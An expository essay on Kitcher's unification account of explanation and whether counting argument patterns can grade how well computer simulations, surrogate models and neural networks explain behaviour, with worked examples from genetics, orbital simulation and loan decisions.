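# Counting argument patterns: Kitcher's unification account as a measure of how well simulations and learned models explain AI behaviour

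## Kitcher's account of explanation and the proposal to measure simulations by it

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher holds that science explains by unifying. On this view, scientists explain when they derive descriptions of many different phenomena by using the same few argument patterns again and again. Kitcher developed the idea in two papers, in 1981 and 1989, as an alternative to the view that explaining an event means tracing its causes.

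If fewer argument patterns make for a better explanation, then two explanations of the same facts can be compared by counting their patterns. This has some appeal in artificial intelligence, where the proposed explanation is often a large program. A researcher who wants to know why an AI system behaves as it does may simulate it, or train a simpler model to imitate it. The imitation may match the behaviour very well without making it any easier to understand. A pattern count might measure how much the imitation explains, if someone can first settle what to count.

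### Hempel's model and two counterexamples

The modern debate began in 1948, when Hempel and Oppenheim set out in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* to describe how science answers "why?" as well as "what?". Their deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means, roughly, "to do with laws") treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes whatever needs explaining. The premises must be true, entail the conclusion, and include at least one law of nature without which the argument would fail.

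The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates the model with the planet Mars. An astronomer can deduce where Mars will be on a later date from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. The deduction explains why Mars is there on that date. Such a deduction must use a law, not just a true generalization. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" helps to explain why a particular gas expanded, whereas "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", even if true, doesn't explain why any member is bald. Hempel never found a general criterion for separating laws from accidental generalizations like this one, and no later proposal has won general acceptance.

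A worse difficulty is that some arguments meet all of Hempel's conditions and explain nothing. Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* retells the best-known cases, including one about a flagpole. From the height of the pole, the elevation of the sun and the laws of light, we can deduce the length of the pole's shadow, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow. We can just as validly deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, the sun's elevation and the same laws, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is as tall as it is.

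In the other case, a magician casts a spell over a sample of table salt, which makes it "hexed" salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this generalization looks fully lawlike, since all salt does. We can therefore deduce that the sample dissolved from the premises that it was hexed and that someone put it in water, even though the spell had nothing to do with its dissolving.

Hempel and Oppenheim saw a related problem. Their model should also cover the explanation of one law by another, as when Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion. But Kepler's laws can also be deduced from the conjunction of Kepler's laws with any other law, such as Boyle's law for gases. If deduction from laws were enough for explanation, any law could be explained by conjoining it with another law.

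### Friedman's count of laws

Hempel suggested that an explanation shows that an event was to be expected. Michael Friedman thought this left out understanding. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), he replied that a falling barometer gives us every reason to expect a storm but doesn't help us understand why it came.

Friedman's own proposal starts from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules. Before the theory, physicists had to accept three unconnected facts: gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law relating pressure, volume and temperature; they obey Graham's law of diffusion; and they have particular heat capacities. With the theory, physicists had to accept only that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws also yield Kepler's laws for planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. Friedman writes that "a world with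 fewer independent phenomena is, other things equal, more comprehensible", and he holds that science advances understanding by reducing the number of brute facts, which are facts we have to accept without explanation.

The hard part is the arithmetic. Anyone can turn four laws into one by writing "and" between them, and any single law is logically equivalent to a set of two, or of twenty. Friedman therefore counted only laws that are *independently acceptable*, meaning roughly that we could have good grounds for believing one which are not already sufficient grounds for believing the other. The definitions run as follows, where K is the set of laws that the scientific community accepts:

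- A *partition* of a law S is a set of laws that together are equivalent to S, each acceptable independently of S.
- A law is *K-atomic* if it has no partition.
- The *K-cardinality* of a set of laws is the size of the smallest set of K-atomic laws equivalent to it.
- S *reduces* a set of laws Δ if adding S lowers this number: K-card(Δ ∪ {S}) < K-card(Δ).

One law then explains another if the second is among its independently acceptable consequences and the first reduces the set of those consequences. Suppose mechanics counts as a single atomic law whose independently acceptable consequences are the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws, counting Kepler's as one. The K-cardinality of this set is four. Adding mechanics lowers it to one, because the four laws all follow from mechanics. Adding only the conjunction of the four leaves it at four, because the conjunction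 can be divided into the same four laws. The account therefore rules out explaining laws by merely conjoining them, the problem that troubled Hempel.

Kitcher replied in 1976 that, under Friedman's definition, only a K-atomic law can explain anything. But the Boyle–Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how an ideal gas expands when no heat enters or leaves it. Each law is acceptable without the other, so their conjunction is not K-atomic and, under Friedman's definition, cannot explain the expansion.

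Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, agree that the objection defeats the definition, but they think a stricter notion of entailment, one that allows no idle terms in the premises, could save the idea behind it. They also raise a more basic objection. Two people might accept the same three laws, the third of which entails the other two. One has separate evidence for each law, while the other has evidence only for the third and believes the first two because they follow from it. On Friedman's account, the third law explains the other two for the first person but explains nothing for the second. This result is awkward for a theory of explanation, and it would make the account unusable as a measure, because two people who accept the same laws would grade the same explanation differently if they had different evidence for those laws.

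### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher kept Friedman's idea that explanation reduces the number of something, but he counted ways of deriving things instead of laws. In the 1989 version of his account, the reason is that understanding comes from seeing common patterns in situations that at first looked different. Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, had presented unification as an unofficial view that Hempel's school, the logical empiricists, sometimes suggested alongside their official one.

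Kitcher starts with K, the set of all statements that a scientific community accepts at a given time, which he assumes to be consistent. The *explanatory store* over K, written E(K), is the set of derivations that best unifies K. For people who believe K, a derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to the store. A derivation here is a sequence of statements, each marked either as a premise or as following from earlier statements by a stated rule.

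An *argument pattern* is a form that many derivations can share, and it has three parts. The first is a schematic argument, a sequence of sentences with dummy letters in place of some of the words. Kitcher gives the example line "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", made from a sentence about sickle-cell anaemia ("homozygous" means having two copies of the same version of a gene). The second part is a set of filling instructions, which specify what may replace each dummy letter. Here the name of a gene version replaces A and the name of a trait replaces P. The third part is a classification, which identifies which lines are premises, which lines follow from which, and by what rules.

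Kitcher writes out several patterns from the history of genetics. The earliest, which he labels "Mendel" and dates to 1900, answers questions about how a trait will be distributed among offspring. The versions of a gene are *alleles*, an individual's combination of alleles is its *genotype*, and its visible traits are its *phenotype*. In slightly simplified wording, the schematic argument is this:

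1. There are two alleles, A and a, of which A is dominant and a recessive.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and individuals with aa have trait P′.
3. The individuals in the family tree, i₁ to i_N, have the genotypes G₁ to G_N. (A check accompanies this line: lines 2 and 3 must agree with the traits that the family tree records.)
4. If an individual has alleles y and z, the chance that it passes y to any one of its offspring is ½.
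5. For a cross between two given individuals, the expected distribution of genotypes among the offspring is D, and so on for every cross in the tree.
6. For the same cross, the expected distribution of phenotypes is E, and so on for every cross.

Under the filling instructions, names of alleles replace A and a, names of traits replace P and P′, names of individuals replace the i's, and combinations such as Aa replace the G's. An explicit assignment of relative frequencies to genotypes replaces D, and one to phenotypes replaces E. In the classification, lines 1 to 4 are premises, line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 by the principles of probability, and line 6 follows from lines 5 and 2.

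Peas and sickle-cell anaemia both appear in Kitcher's essay, and each gives a simple filling of the pattern.

| Dummy letter | A cross of two hybrid pea plants | A couple with sickle-cell anaemia in the family |
|---|---|---|
| A, a | allele for round seeds, allele for wrinkled seeds | ordinary allele, sickling allele |
| P, P′ | round seeds, wrinkled seeds | no anaemia, anaemia |
| Individuals and genotypes | both plants Aa | mother Aa, father aa |
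| D | ¼ AA, ½ Aa, ¼ aa | ½ Aa, ½ aa |
| E | ¾ round, ¼ wrinkled | ½ without anaemia, ½ with it |

In the pea column, each parent passes on the wrinkled allele with a chance of one half, so a seed gets two copies, which it needs to be wrinkled, with a chance of ½ × ½, or a quarter. In the anaemia column, the mother is healthy, so line 2 allows her to be either AA or Aa. If the family tree shows that she already has a child with anaemia, the check on line 3 rules out AA, because an AA mother could not have passed on a sickling allele. The same pattern covers both cases, although peas and human blood seem to have little in common.

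### Three criteria and no weights

Kitcher calls a pattern *stringent* to the extent that it restricts its instances. Mendel's pattern is fairly stringent, since every instance must refer to alleles, dominance and transmission and follow the same six steps. A logician's pattern such as "all F are G; this is F; so this is G" fixes the steps but allows any vocabulary. The notion breaks down at the extremes, because every argument is an instance of a pattern with no requirements, and a pattern that leaves nothing open has only itself as an instance. Kitcher offers no general way to compare the stringency of two patterns when one restricts logic more and the other restricts vocabulary more.

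Kitcher selects the explanatory store, E(K), by comparing sets of derivations. The candidates are all the sets whose derivations have only valid steps and premises that belong to K. A collection of patterns generates a set if every derivation in the set is an instance of some pattern in the collection. The collection must also be *complete*, meaning that the set includes every acceptable derivation that fits any pattern in the collection. Kitcher adds this requirement to rule out cherry-picking. Someone who accepts a pattern as explaining the path of Mars, and agrees that it also yields the path of Venus, cannot reject it for Venus. Kitcher judges each set by its best complete collection, and E(K) is the set with the best collection overall.

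What makes one collection better than another is its unifying power, which depends on three things:

- *Coverage*: the more conclusions the patterns can derive from K, the better.
- *Stringency*: the more tightly the patterns restrict their instances, the better.
- *Paucity*: the fewer patterns, the better.

Kitcher does not specify how many extra conclusions would make up for one more pattern, or how much looser a pattern may become to widen coverage. He concedes that for some possible bodies of belief there may be no fact about how to weigh these criteria, and so no fact about which derivations belong to the explanatory store. He defends the account by arguing that the real cases in the history of science are easier, and that his incomplete criteria are good enough to settle them. He relies on this when he answers the flagpole and salt examples, and when he argues that a pattern loose enough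 to derive anything unifies nothing.

This seems a fair defence for a philosopher asking why Newton's physics explained more than its rivals did, because the differences are so large that almost any weighting would give the same answer. It helps much less for grading two explanations that explain about equally well.

### Networks, simulations and surrogates

Kitcher mentions AI in a footnote, though it was not his subject. He reports that Kenneth Schaffner had pointed him to work in AI as a possible way to develop the account, and that Paul Churchland had recommended connectionism, the study of neural networks. He grants that his own reliance on formal logic might prove "ham-fisted".

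A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input list might encode a photograph, a loan application or some text. Each layer of the network multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights by starting from roughly random values and adjusting them slightly, over many examples, until the network produces the outputs its designers want. A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues, and large ones have many billions of weights. Someone with access to the weights can read them all but will usually learn nothing from them.

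A simulation is a program run to find out how some system behaves. *A Formal Framework for Computer Simulations* distinguishes two ways of understanding the term, as a technique for solving the equations of a mathematical model or as a description of patterns of behaviour in the system itself. The difference matters because the program is rarely a plain copy of the equations. In *Varying the explanatory span*, Durán (2017) uses the example of a satellite that a planet's gravity stretches and squeezes as it orbits. The mathematical model treats the satellite as a point, while the program treats it as three masses joined by springs. The output shows spikes in the shape of the orbit, which a real satellite would also produce, and a slow downward drift that comes only from rounding errors. The equations alone cannot account for the drift. Durán therefore says that the *simulation model*, the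 program with all its additions, does the explaining, and that it explains, in the first instance, the simulation's own results.

A *surrogate* is a simpler or more readable model that stands in for a network. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide on loans. An analyst could feed it a hundred thousand applications, record the decisions, and fit a short list of rules that reproduces nearly all of them. The rules may still have little in common with how the network reaches its decisions. *Faithfulness* is the usual word for how accurately an explanation describes the process that produces the behaviour, beyond matching its outputs.

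People who ask for an explanation of an AI system's behaviour may want different things. They may ask about a single output, such as why a bank's network turned down a particular applicant, or about a regularity, such as why it turns down so many people who have recently moved house. They may also want to know why training produced a network like that. Even the question about the single applicant can change with the alternative the questioner has in mind. Kitcher takes this point from Bas van Fraassen and illustrates it with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anyone.

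In one sense the bank's network needs no explaining, because each decision follows by arithmetic from its code, its weights and the application. These premises contain no obvious law of nature, which Hempel's model requires. But even if someone supplied one, few people would feel they understood the decision any better.

### The proposal, and three things to count

Durán argues that Kitcher's account suits computer simulations, and uses it to say what it means for a simulation to explain its results. The proposal to measure simulations also uses the account to grade them, so that **a simulation explains better the more it reduces the number of independent patterns needed to derive a given set of phenomena.** Patterns are independent if dropping any one of them would leave some of the phenomena without a derivation. The same grade would apply to learned models, including surrogates.

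The grade only partly follows Kitcher's account, on which a derivation either belongs to the single best store or doesn't. Roche and Sober endorse James Woodward's complaint that this makes explanation winner-takes-all, so that if one thing explains a phenomenon, nothing else does. A grade also has to rank the stores below the best one. Kitcher also denies that we can judge explanations one by one, because their worth comes from the set they belong to. So anyone who grades a simulation has to fix in advance which phenomena it must cover, and hold coverage and stringency steady while counting patterns. Otherwise the count means very little.

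Fewer patterns may not always be better. Roche and Sober point out that if a rose and a fire hydrant are both red, the right explanations of the two facts are unrelated. An account that forced them under one pattern would be worse. Kitcher allows that the world as a whole might be messy and need a great many basic patterns, however hard we try to unify it. The same may be true of a neural network. If a network works through two hundred unrelated mechanisms, a good explanation of it will have two hundred patterns, and an explanation with only five will have got something wrong.

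Confusion most often arises because "reducing the number of things we have to accept" can refer to three different counts. Friedman counts brute facts, and Kitcher counts patterns. A third option is to count the premises inside a pattern, which amounts to measuring how long the derivation is and how much has to go into it.

Kitcher's own genetics example shows that the counts don't always change together. After Mendel's pattern he writes out three successors, ending with one that he names after Watson and Crick. The successors first replace the assumption that genes at different places on the chromosomes pass to offspring independently with a line that can be filled in differently for each case, and later do the same with the fixed chance of one half. The last pattern adds the DNA sequences of the alleles, the way cells make proteins from them, and details of cell biology and embryology.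 The number of patterns stays at one, since each version replaces the one before, but the number of premises goes up a good deal. One type of brute fact disappears, at least in principle, because the last pattern derives which genotypes go with which traits, while Mendel's pattern simply assumes it (line 2). In practice biologists rarely know enough to complete that derivation. Sickle-cell anaemia is one of the cases where they come closest.

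Steffen Ducheyne's criticism of Kitcher depends on the same distinction. Kitcher's favourite case of unification is Newton, and the 1981 paper gives a five-line Newtonian pattern for a single moving body: state the force on the body, state its acceleration, bring in the law that force equals mass times acceleration, combine the three, and solve for the body's position over time. In *Newton’s Notion and Practice of Unification*, Ducheyne objects that Newton did not explain the tides this way. At the harbour of Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, the water stood still on certain days. Newton accounted for this by supposing that two equal tides reached the harbour by different channels, six hours apart. Other harbours need other suppositions, so Ducheyne concludes that no single pattern covers them.

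A defender of Kitcher could answer that one pattern does cover them, if it includes a line for local conditions. That keeps the pattern count at one and moves the variety into the premises. But if that line can be filled in with any local conditions at all, the pattern becomes less stringent.

The bank's network and its surrogate raise the same problem. Suppose the network has a hundred million weights, and the surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of eleven yes-or-no tests on things like income and age, with twelve possible outcomes. On one natural way of writing them down, the network is a single pattern, because it puts every application through the same arithmetic. That pattern has a hundred million numbers among its premises, each a brute fact about how training turned out. The tree is twelve patterns, one for each route through the tests. Each pattern has a handful of premises,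 and the tree's brute facts are its eleven thresholds. The network is therefore the better explanation of the bank's decisions if we count patterns, by one to twelve, but the tree is better by a factor of millions if we count premises or brute facts.

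## Writing a simulation as an argument pattern

An argument pattern ends in a conclusion, so writing a simulation as one requires first deciding what the conclusion is about. If an astronomer simulates a moon, the conclusion could describe the moon or the numbers the computer produced. Philosophers disagree about which it should describe, and the choice affects which premises belong in the argument.

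### Equations or program

Paul Weirich, in *The Explanatory Power of Models and Simulations* (2011), and Ulrich Krohs, in *How Digital Computer Simulations Explain Real-World Processes* (2008), both hold that the conclusion is about the world and that a mathematical model explains it, while the computer only finds the model's solutions. In Weirich's example, a market simulation explains how the market comes to allocate goods efficiently if the model behind the simulation explains it.

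Krohs pays more attention to how programmers turn equations into a program. They replace continuous equations with step-by-step ones (discretisation), handle the errors this causes, and make further changes only to keep the calculation running smoothly. Krohs concludes that the finished program describes a mechanism that nobody believes exists in the world, so the program cannot explain the world, and any explanation has to take "a detour via the theoretical model".

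Durán starts from much the same facts and draws the opposite conclusion, that the program explains its own output. The simulation model therefore goes among the premises, and the simulation's results go in the conclusion. Researchers can apply the explanation to the world only after they have worked out which results represent something real, and sometimes none do. For example, a programmer can set the gravitational constant to 2 instead of about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, and the results will still need explaining even though no such world exists. Durán already took this position in his dissertation, *Explaining simulated phenomena* (2014), where the thing to explain is a "simulated phenomenon".

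His later paper, *A Formal Framework for Computer Simulations*, traces the dispute to the two meanings of "simulation". Weirich and Krohs mean a technique for solving equations, but some simulations don't fit that description. One simulation of influenza in Italy combined census data, a database of the world's airports and the direct flights between them, and a model of how the disease spreads within each local population. The computer had no single set of equations to solve.

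Even where a simulation has equations, the computer doesn't strictly solve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out that discretised equations only approximate the originals, and that modellers sometimes choose their equations so that the discretisation errors cancel out. The equations then work only in combination with the method of calculation, and it is hard to see how they could provide the explanation alone.

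Krohs is still right that springs in a program don't explain the behaviour of a moon that has no springs, unless someone shows what the springs stand for. But Durán's choice is safer for counting patterns, because it includes everything that the result depended on. Under that choice, a good grade would mean only that the program accounts well for its own output, and someone would still have to show that the output resembles the world.

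### A satellite on springs

Durán's satellite comes from a textbook by Woolfson and Pert, *An Introduction to Computer Simulations* (1999). Its orbit is elongated. The planet pulls harder on the satellite's near side than on its far side, and the difference is greatest when the satellite is closest to the planet, so the satellite expands and contracts once each orbit. Because the satellite isn't perfectly elastic, some of the energy turns into heat and radiates away, while the total angular momentum (roughly, the amount of rotation in the whole system) stays the same.

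In the program, the planet is a single point, and the satellite's three masses are equal and form a triangle, with a spring along each side. Each spring resists stretching, and an extra term in its force depends on how fast its length is changing. That term produces the loss of energy. Woolfson and Pert ran the program with these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mass of the planet | 2 × 10²⁷ kg (close to Jupiter's) |
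| Mass of the satellite | 3 × 10²² kg (close to that of Triton, Neptune's largest moon) |
| Starting distance | 100,000 km |
| Starting eccentricity of the orbit | 0.6 |
| Unstretched length of each spring | 1,000 km |
| First time step | 10 seconds |
| Total simulated time | 125,000 seconds (nearly 35 hours) |
| Tolerated error in position | 100 m |

Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, from 0 for a circle towards 1 for a very long, thin ellipse. The satellite starts at its farthest point from the planet, so with these values it takes a little under two and a half hours to complete an orbit, and the run covers about fifteen orbits. The values also bring the satellite within 25,000 km of the planet's centre. Jupiter's radius is about 70,000 km, so a real moon on this path would have crashed during its first orbit. The program treats the planet as a point, so it registers no collision.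 Durán is surely right that results like these need some checking before anyone uses them to explain a real moon.

The program's output includes a graph of eccentricity over time, with a spike at each closest approach. The spikes occur because the bulge that the planet raises on the satellite is misaligned with the planet, lagging behind as the satellite comes in and running ahead as it goes out. The planet's pull on the bulge speeds up the satellite's spin on the way in and slows it on the way out. Since total angular momentum stays the same, the orbit loses angular momentum to the spin and then regains it, and the eccentricity briefly jumps.

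The graph also drifts slowly downwards, towards a circular orbit. Durán attributes the drift to rounding errors in the Runge–Kutta method, a standard routine for advancing a system from one moment to the next. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, and the small errors this causes can add up over a long run. He therefore claims that only the program can explain the drift.

He is probably wrong about this, or at best half right. The mathematical model includes these two equations for the energy E and the angular momentum H of the orbit:

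E = −GMm / 2a

H = m √(GMa(1 − e²))

Here M and m are the masses of the planet and the satellite, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e is the eccentricity. Friction inside the satellite makes E more negative, so a must shrink. H can hardly change, because the satellite's spin accounts for well under a thousandth of the angular momentum. For H to stay nearly constant while a shrinks, 1 − e² must grow, so e falls. If friction makes E ten per cent more negative, 1 − e² rises from 0.64 to 0.704, and the eccentricity drops from 0.6 to 0.54.

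So the equations predict a downward drift even without rounding errors. *Secular Effects of Tidal Friction on the Planet-Satellite Systems*, on the same kind of friction, starts from the same combination of falling energy and constant total angular momentum. In one passage Durán calls the errors only "partly responsible". Two more runs would probably settle the matter, one with the friction switched off to see whether the drift goes away, and one with shorter time steps to see whether it stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the second test, checking that the output stabilizes as the steps get finer, among the most important ways to verify a simulation when the exact solution is unknown.

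The example therefore doesn't show that the equations leave something out. The springs don't show this either, because Durán's own statement of the mathematical model includes their force law. They may fit better with an intermediate view, described in the handbook chapter *Computer simulations*, that a simulation model is a new type of mathematical model with its own methodology. Durán's general argument can still hold without the example, because other simulations do produce artefacts. His mistake, if it is one, was to class the drift as an error without first checking what followed from the premises.

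### The program as a pattern

Durán then writes the program out in Kitcher's format. In simplified wording, his schematic argument runs:

1. There are two bodies, I and J, and I is much the heavier.
2. The orbit has a semi-major axis A and an eccentricity E.
3. J consists of three equal masses at positions POS(1), POS(2) and POS(3), which form an equilateral triangle when nothing stretches them.
4. The bodies have relative velocities VEL(1), VEL(2) and VEL(3).
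5. (Durán puts only dots here, to stand for further premises.)
6. The subroutine NBODY advances the system by the Runge–Kutta method.
7. The subroutine STORE keeps the positions and velocities along the way, with equations that give the distance, energy and angular momentum.
8. The subroutine ACC calculates the acceleration of each body from its interactions with all the others.
9. The spikes are due to an exchange between spin and orbital angular momentum around closest approach.

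The filling instructions replace I with a planet, J with a satellite, and the other letters with numbers such as those in the table. According to the classification, lines 1 to 5 are premises, lines 6 to 8 are subroutines whose equations come from substituting equals for equals, and line 9 follows from lines 6 to 8.

Durán adds comments that list the forces at work, state that the program uses standard units, and describe how it chooses its time steps. The program takes two steps of the same length and compares the result with that of a single step twice as long. If the positions agree to within 100 m, it accepts the two steps and doubles the length for the next step. If they don't, it halves the length and tries again.

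This resembles Kitcher's pattern for Mendel, except that not every later line follows from the earlier ones. Lines 6 to 8 don't yield line 9's claim about what the spikes are *due to*. The run produces a long list of positions and velocities, and from these a list of eccentricities. To reach line 9, someone has to compare the spin with the orbital angular momentum at each moment and notice that one falls as the other rises. That comparison should have its own line in the pattern, and so should friction if the pattern is also to cover the drift. The equations Durán writes out for ACC cover the springs and gravity, but friction, which drains energy from the satellite, appears only in the filling instructions and the comments.

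Durán presents this as one possible reconstruction among several, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished proof. He allows that others might replace a subroutine with a single line stating its inputs and outputs, as long as the documentation is good enough. This is sensible for a program too large to write out in full, but it makes the number of lines depend on how much detail the writer chooses to include. A writer who included very little could reduce the whole program to the line "run the program and read the result".

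### Errors that nobody can derive

Durán also uses the comments in a way that matters more for counting. By his account, Kitcher's comments give minor details about a pattern's limits and possible corrections to it. Durán also uses them to record information that helps explain the results but that no one can derive. His main example is the errors of the Runge–Kutta method.

He can give only the order of magnitude for these. If h is the length of a time step, the discretisation error in one step is of the order of hᵖ⁺¹, and the accumulated error over the run is of the order of hᵖ. For the usual version of the method p is 4, so halving the step cuts the accumulated error to about a sixteenth. This is useful, but it doesn't tell us whether the drift is upward or downward.

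An explanation of a drift is therefore not a derivation if it relies on such a comment. In Kitcher's account, every line of a derivation is either a premise or follows from earlier lines, and here the conclusion doesn't follow even if we add the comment as a premise. Durán concedes that the arrangement isn't ideal and that it limits what the simulation can explain. When someone can measure the error, he prefers to state it as an extra line in the schematic argument. This restores the derivation if the line gives both the size and the direction of the error.

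Another repair doesn't require measuring the error. Imbert (2017), in *Simulations, explication, compréhension*, describes a run as a chain of formal deductions, in which each state of the computer follows from the previous one by fixed rules. One advantage is that no assumption can stay tacit, because the computer can only calculate with assumptions that someone has put into the code. Rounding is one of the fixed rules, so if the premises include this computer's rules for arithmetic, the whole output follows from them, including any drift that rounding causes. Nobody can derive how far the output is from the exact solution, because nobody has that solution, but the output is what Durán set out to explain.

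This takes a lot of premises. The same algorithm can give different results on another machine, in another programming language, or with another compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions), so the premises would have to include these details too. If the grader finds that too much, they could instead remove the drift from the list of phenomena the simulation has to cover. Either option is honest, but leaving the errors in the comments isn't, because the grader would then credit the simulation with a result that it hasn't derived and that depends on uncounted material.

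Durán chooses Kitcher's account partly because a single program can produce many different results if someone changes its settings. He adds that, with other subroutines, the masses could become electric charges and the force law could be one for molecules. But changing a subroutine changes a line of the pattern, which is different from filling in a letter. Durán writes in a footnote, "This is not to say that computer simulations are unificatory systems", and leaves it as a future task to show in what respects they unify. His paper therefore supports the idea that a simulation can be written as a pattern, but not the idea that it thereby rates well on Kitcher's account.

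### Kepler's areas and the narrowness of a run

Imbert argues that simulations favour unification in some respects. A program applies one scheme of deduction to a wide range of starting conditions. It can also extend an existing pattern to cases that people could not work out by hand, as when astronomers use Newton's pattern to simulate the precise paths of comets. Kitcher wants a few patterns to cover as much as possible, so this wider coverage can only improve unification.

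What a single run establishes is another matter. Imbert explains why with Kepler's area law, according to which the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. In his analysis, Newton's explanation of the law needs three premises:

- Only one force acts on the planet, and it always points towards the sun.
- A force adds momentum in its own direction.
- A body on which no force acts keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed.

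Let S be the sun, and suppose a planet moves from A to B in one second. With no force, it would continue in a straight line and cover an equal distance in the next second, arriving at c. The triangles SAB and SBc then have equal bases, AB and Bc, on the same line, and the same height, so their areas are equal. Suppose instead that at B the planet gets a kick towards the sun. It arrives at C instead of c, and the shift from c to C is parallel to SB. The triangles SBc and SBC share the base SB, and c and C are the same distance from it, so their areas are equal too. The planet therefore sweeps out the same area in both seconds. We get from kicks to a continuous pull by making the intervals shorter and shorter.

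This argument does not depend on how hard the kick is. The law would still hold if gravity were twice as strong, or if it weakened differently with distance. It would even hold if force did not equal mass times acceleration, as long as things still accelerated in the direction of the force. Imbert calls this range of cases the domain of *strict invariance*. It contains every case in which the premises are true and the result therefore stays the same, and it lets us answer questions of the form "would this still happen if...?".

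Imbert takes the idea of *wide invariance* from James Woodward. A generalisation is widely invariant to the extent that we can use it to work out how the result would have changed if some quantity had had a different value.

Suppose someone simulates the orbit of Mars and measures the areas it sweeps out. They are equal, apart from small errors. The programmer can change the starting position and get a new orbit each time, so the program has a great deal of wide invariance. But each run shows only that a planet with this mass, from this starting point and under this force, sweeps out equal areas. Its strict invariance hardly extends beyond the run itself. After a thousand runs, any sensible person would guess the law, but they would not have derived it.

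Counting patterns doesn't capture this difference. All thousand runs fill in the same pattern, so the program counts as one pattern, just as Newton's argument does. The difference appears only in coverage, which depends on the phenomena the grader listed. If the list includes the area law as a general statement, Newton's argument covers it and the program doesn't. If the list contains only the positions of Mars on particular dates, the program covers all of them and Newton's argument covers none.

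Imbert thinks a simulation run usually contains too much detail. If the sea level fell slowly, more and more islands would appear and join up, until a person could walk from one continent to another. Near the level at which this happens, a few numbers called critical exponents describe the statistics of the landscape. A simulation can calculate them for any given landscape, hill by hill, but mathematical proofs show that they depend on only a few features, such as the number of dimensions. The simulation takes the hills as premises, and nothing in the run shows that the exponents don't depend on them.

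Imbert therefore proposes that the more information an explanation rests on, the more reason we have to suspect that some of it is irrelevant. He doesn't fully trust this rule. If an inkwell falls off a table, the roughness of the table and the path of each droplet may all matter to the exact shape of the stain, and no shorter explanation of that shape exists. Many physical phenomena may be like the stain, and we can seldom prove which ones are.

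### Fixes that belong to one program

Simulations can also be less unified than the theories they start from. A climate model rests on the physics of fluids, but no computer can use that physics to calculate the formation of every cloud. Modellers therefore use a simpler description of clouds, which they justify separately and often tune to observations. In other simulations they add a term that represents nothing real, such as an artificial viscosity that corrects a fault in the model.

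Such fixes can work very well, but the physics of fluids is then no longer a sufficient reason to believe the result. Each fix needs its own evidence, and one that works in one program is often useless in another. Imbert compares three simulations of flow: around vehicles, in the atmosphere and in the lungs. All three are about fluids, but they are united by a family resemblance based on shared building blocks, such as the principles of conservation. The social sciences often have no general theory to start from, and he worries that their simulations will form a mosaic of separate studies.

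He leaves open how bad this is. Someone who regards unification as a welcome extra can regret the mosaic and still accept each piece as a good explanation. The mosaic is a more serious problem for someone who grades explanations by counting patterns. If explaining the clouds takes a pattern that serves only one climate model, that pattern adds as much to the count as Newton's does. If the fix is added as a premise instead, the variety moves inside the pattern, as it did with Newton's tides.

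### Long calculations, necessary and unnecessary

At its first step length of ten seconds, the satellite run would take 12,500 steps, too many for anyone to follow in their head. Imbert recalls the physicist Paul Dirac's remark that he understood an equation if he could tell what its solutions were like without solving it. A simulation doesn't give us this kind of understanding by itself. Andrew Wiles could present the main stages of his extremely long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in three lectures, but a long numerical calculation often has no such stages and only repeats the same operations.

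Sometimes the length is avoidable, and scientists often find a shorter proof later. In other cases it seems to be irreducible, however clever the researcher. Imbert's examples come from physics. The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and affect their neighbours. Finding the equilibrium state of a three-dimensional grid is NP-complete, and with every known method the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of magnets. Simulating a gas on a lattice is P-complete. The time grows more slowly, but it seems that no number of extra processors would shorten it drastically, because so much of the work has to be done in order.

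These results concern the hardest cases as the system grows, so a particular grid of magnets may still have a shortcut. For most simulations, Imbert says, we don't know whether one exists. He thinks it is reasonable to keep looking for shorter explanations but unreasonable to reject the long ones in the meantime, since we can already use them to work out when the phenomenon will occur.

Kitcher's account does not penalise length. A run that repeats the same step 12,500 times uses one pattern, and the account favours repeated use of the same pattern. That seems right for the magnets, where the length may be unavoidable. But it is much too generous to give a million-step simulation of Mars, which finds that the areas are equal, the same pattern count as Newton's proof with a few triangles.

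## Writing a neural network as argument patterns

A trained network is also a program, so it should fit the format Durán used for his satellite simulation, with the weights and the input among the premises, the arithmetic as the derivation, and the output as the conclusion. But a network has millions of weights. A few philosophers have argued about whether this matters on Kitcher's account, using the example of a program that reads mammograms.

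### Four explanations of a mammogram reader

The exchange began when Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argued in *What is Interpretability?* against the common view that AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate, because accuracy requires complexity. Their *indefeasibility thesis* is that adding complexity to an explanation of something doesn't make that thing less explainable. This is easy to show with Hempel's deductive model. Suppose a conclusion follows from a law and some observations. If we replace the law with twenty more detailed laws that together entail it, the argument is harder to understand, but the conclusion still follows.

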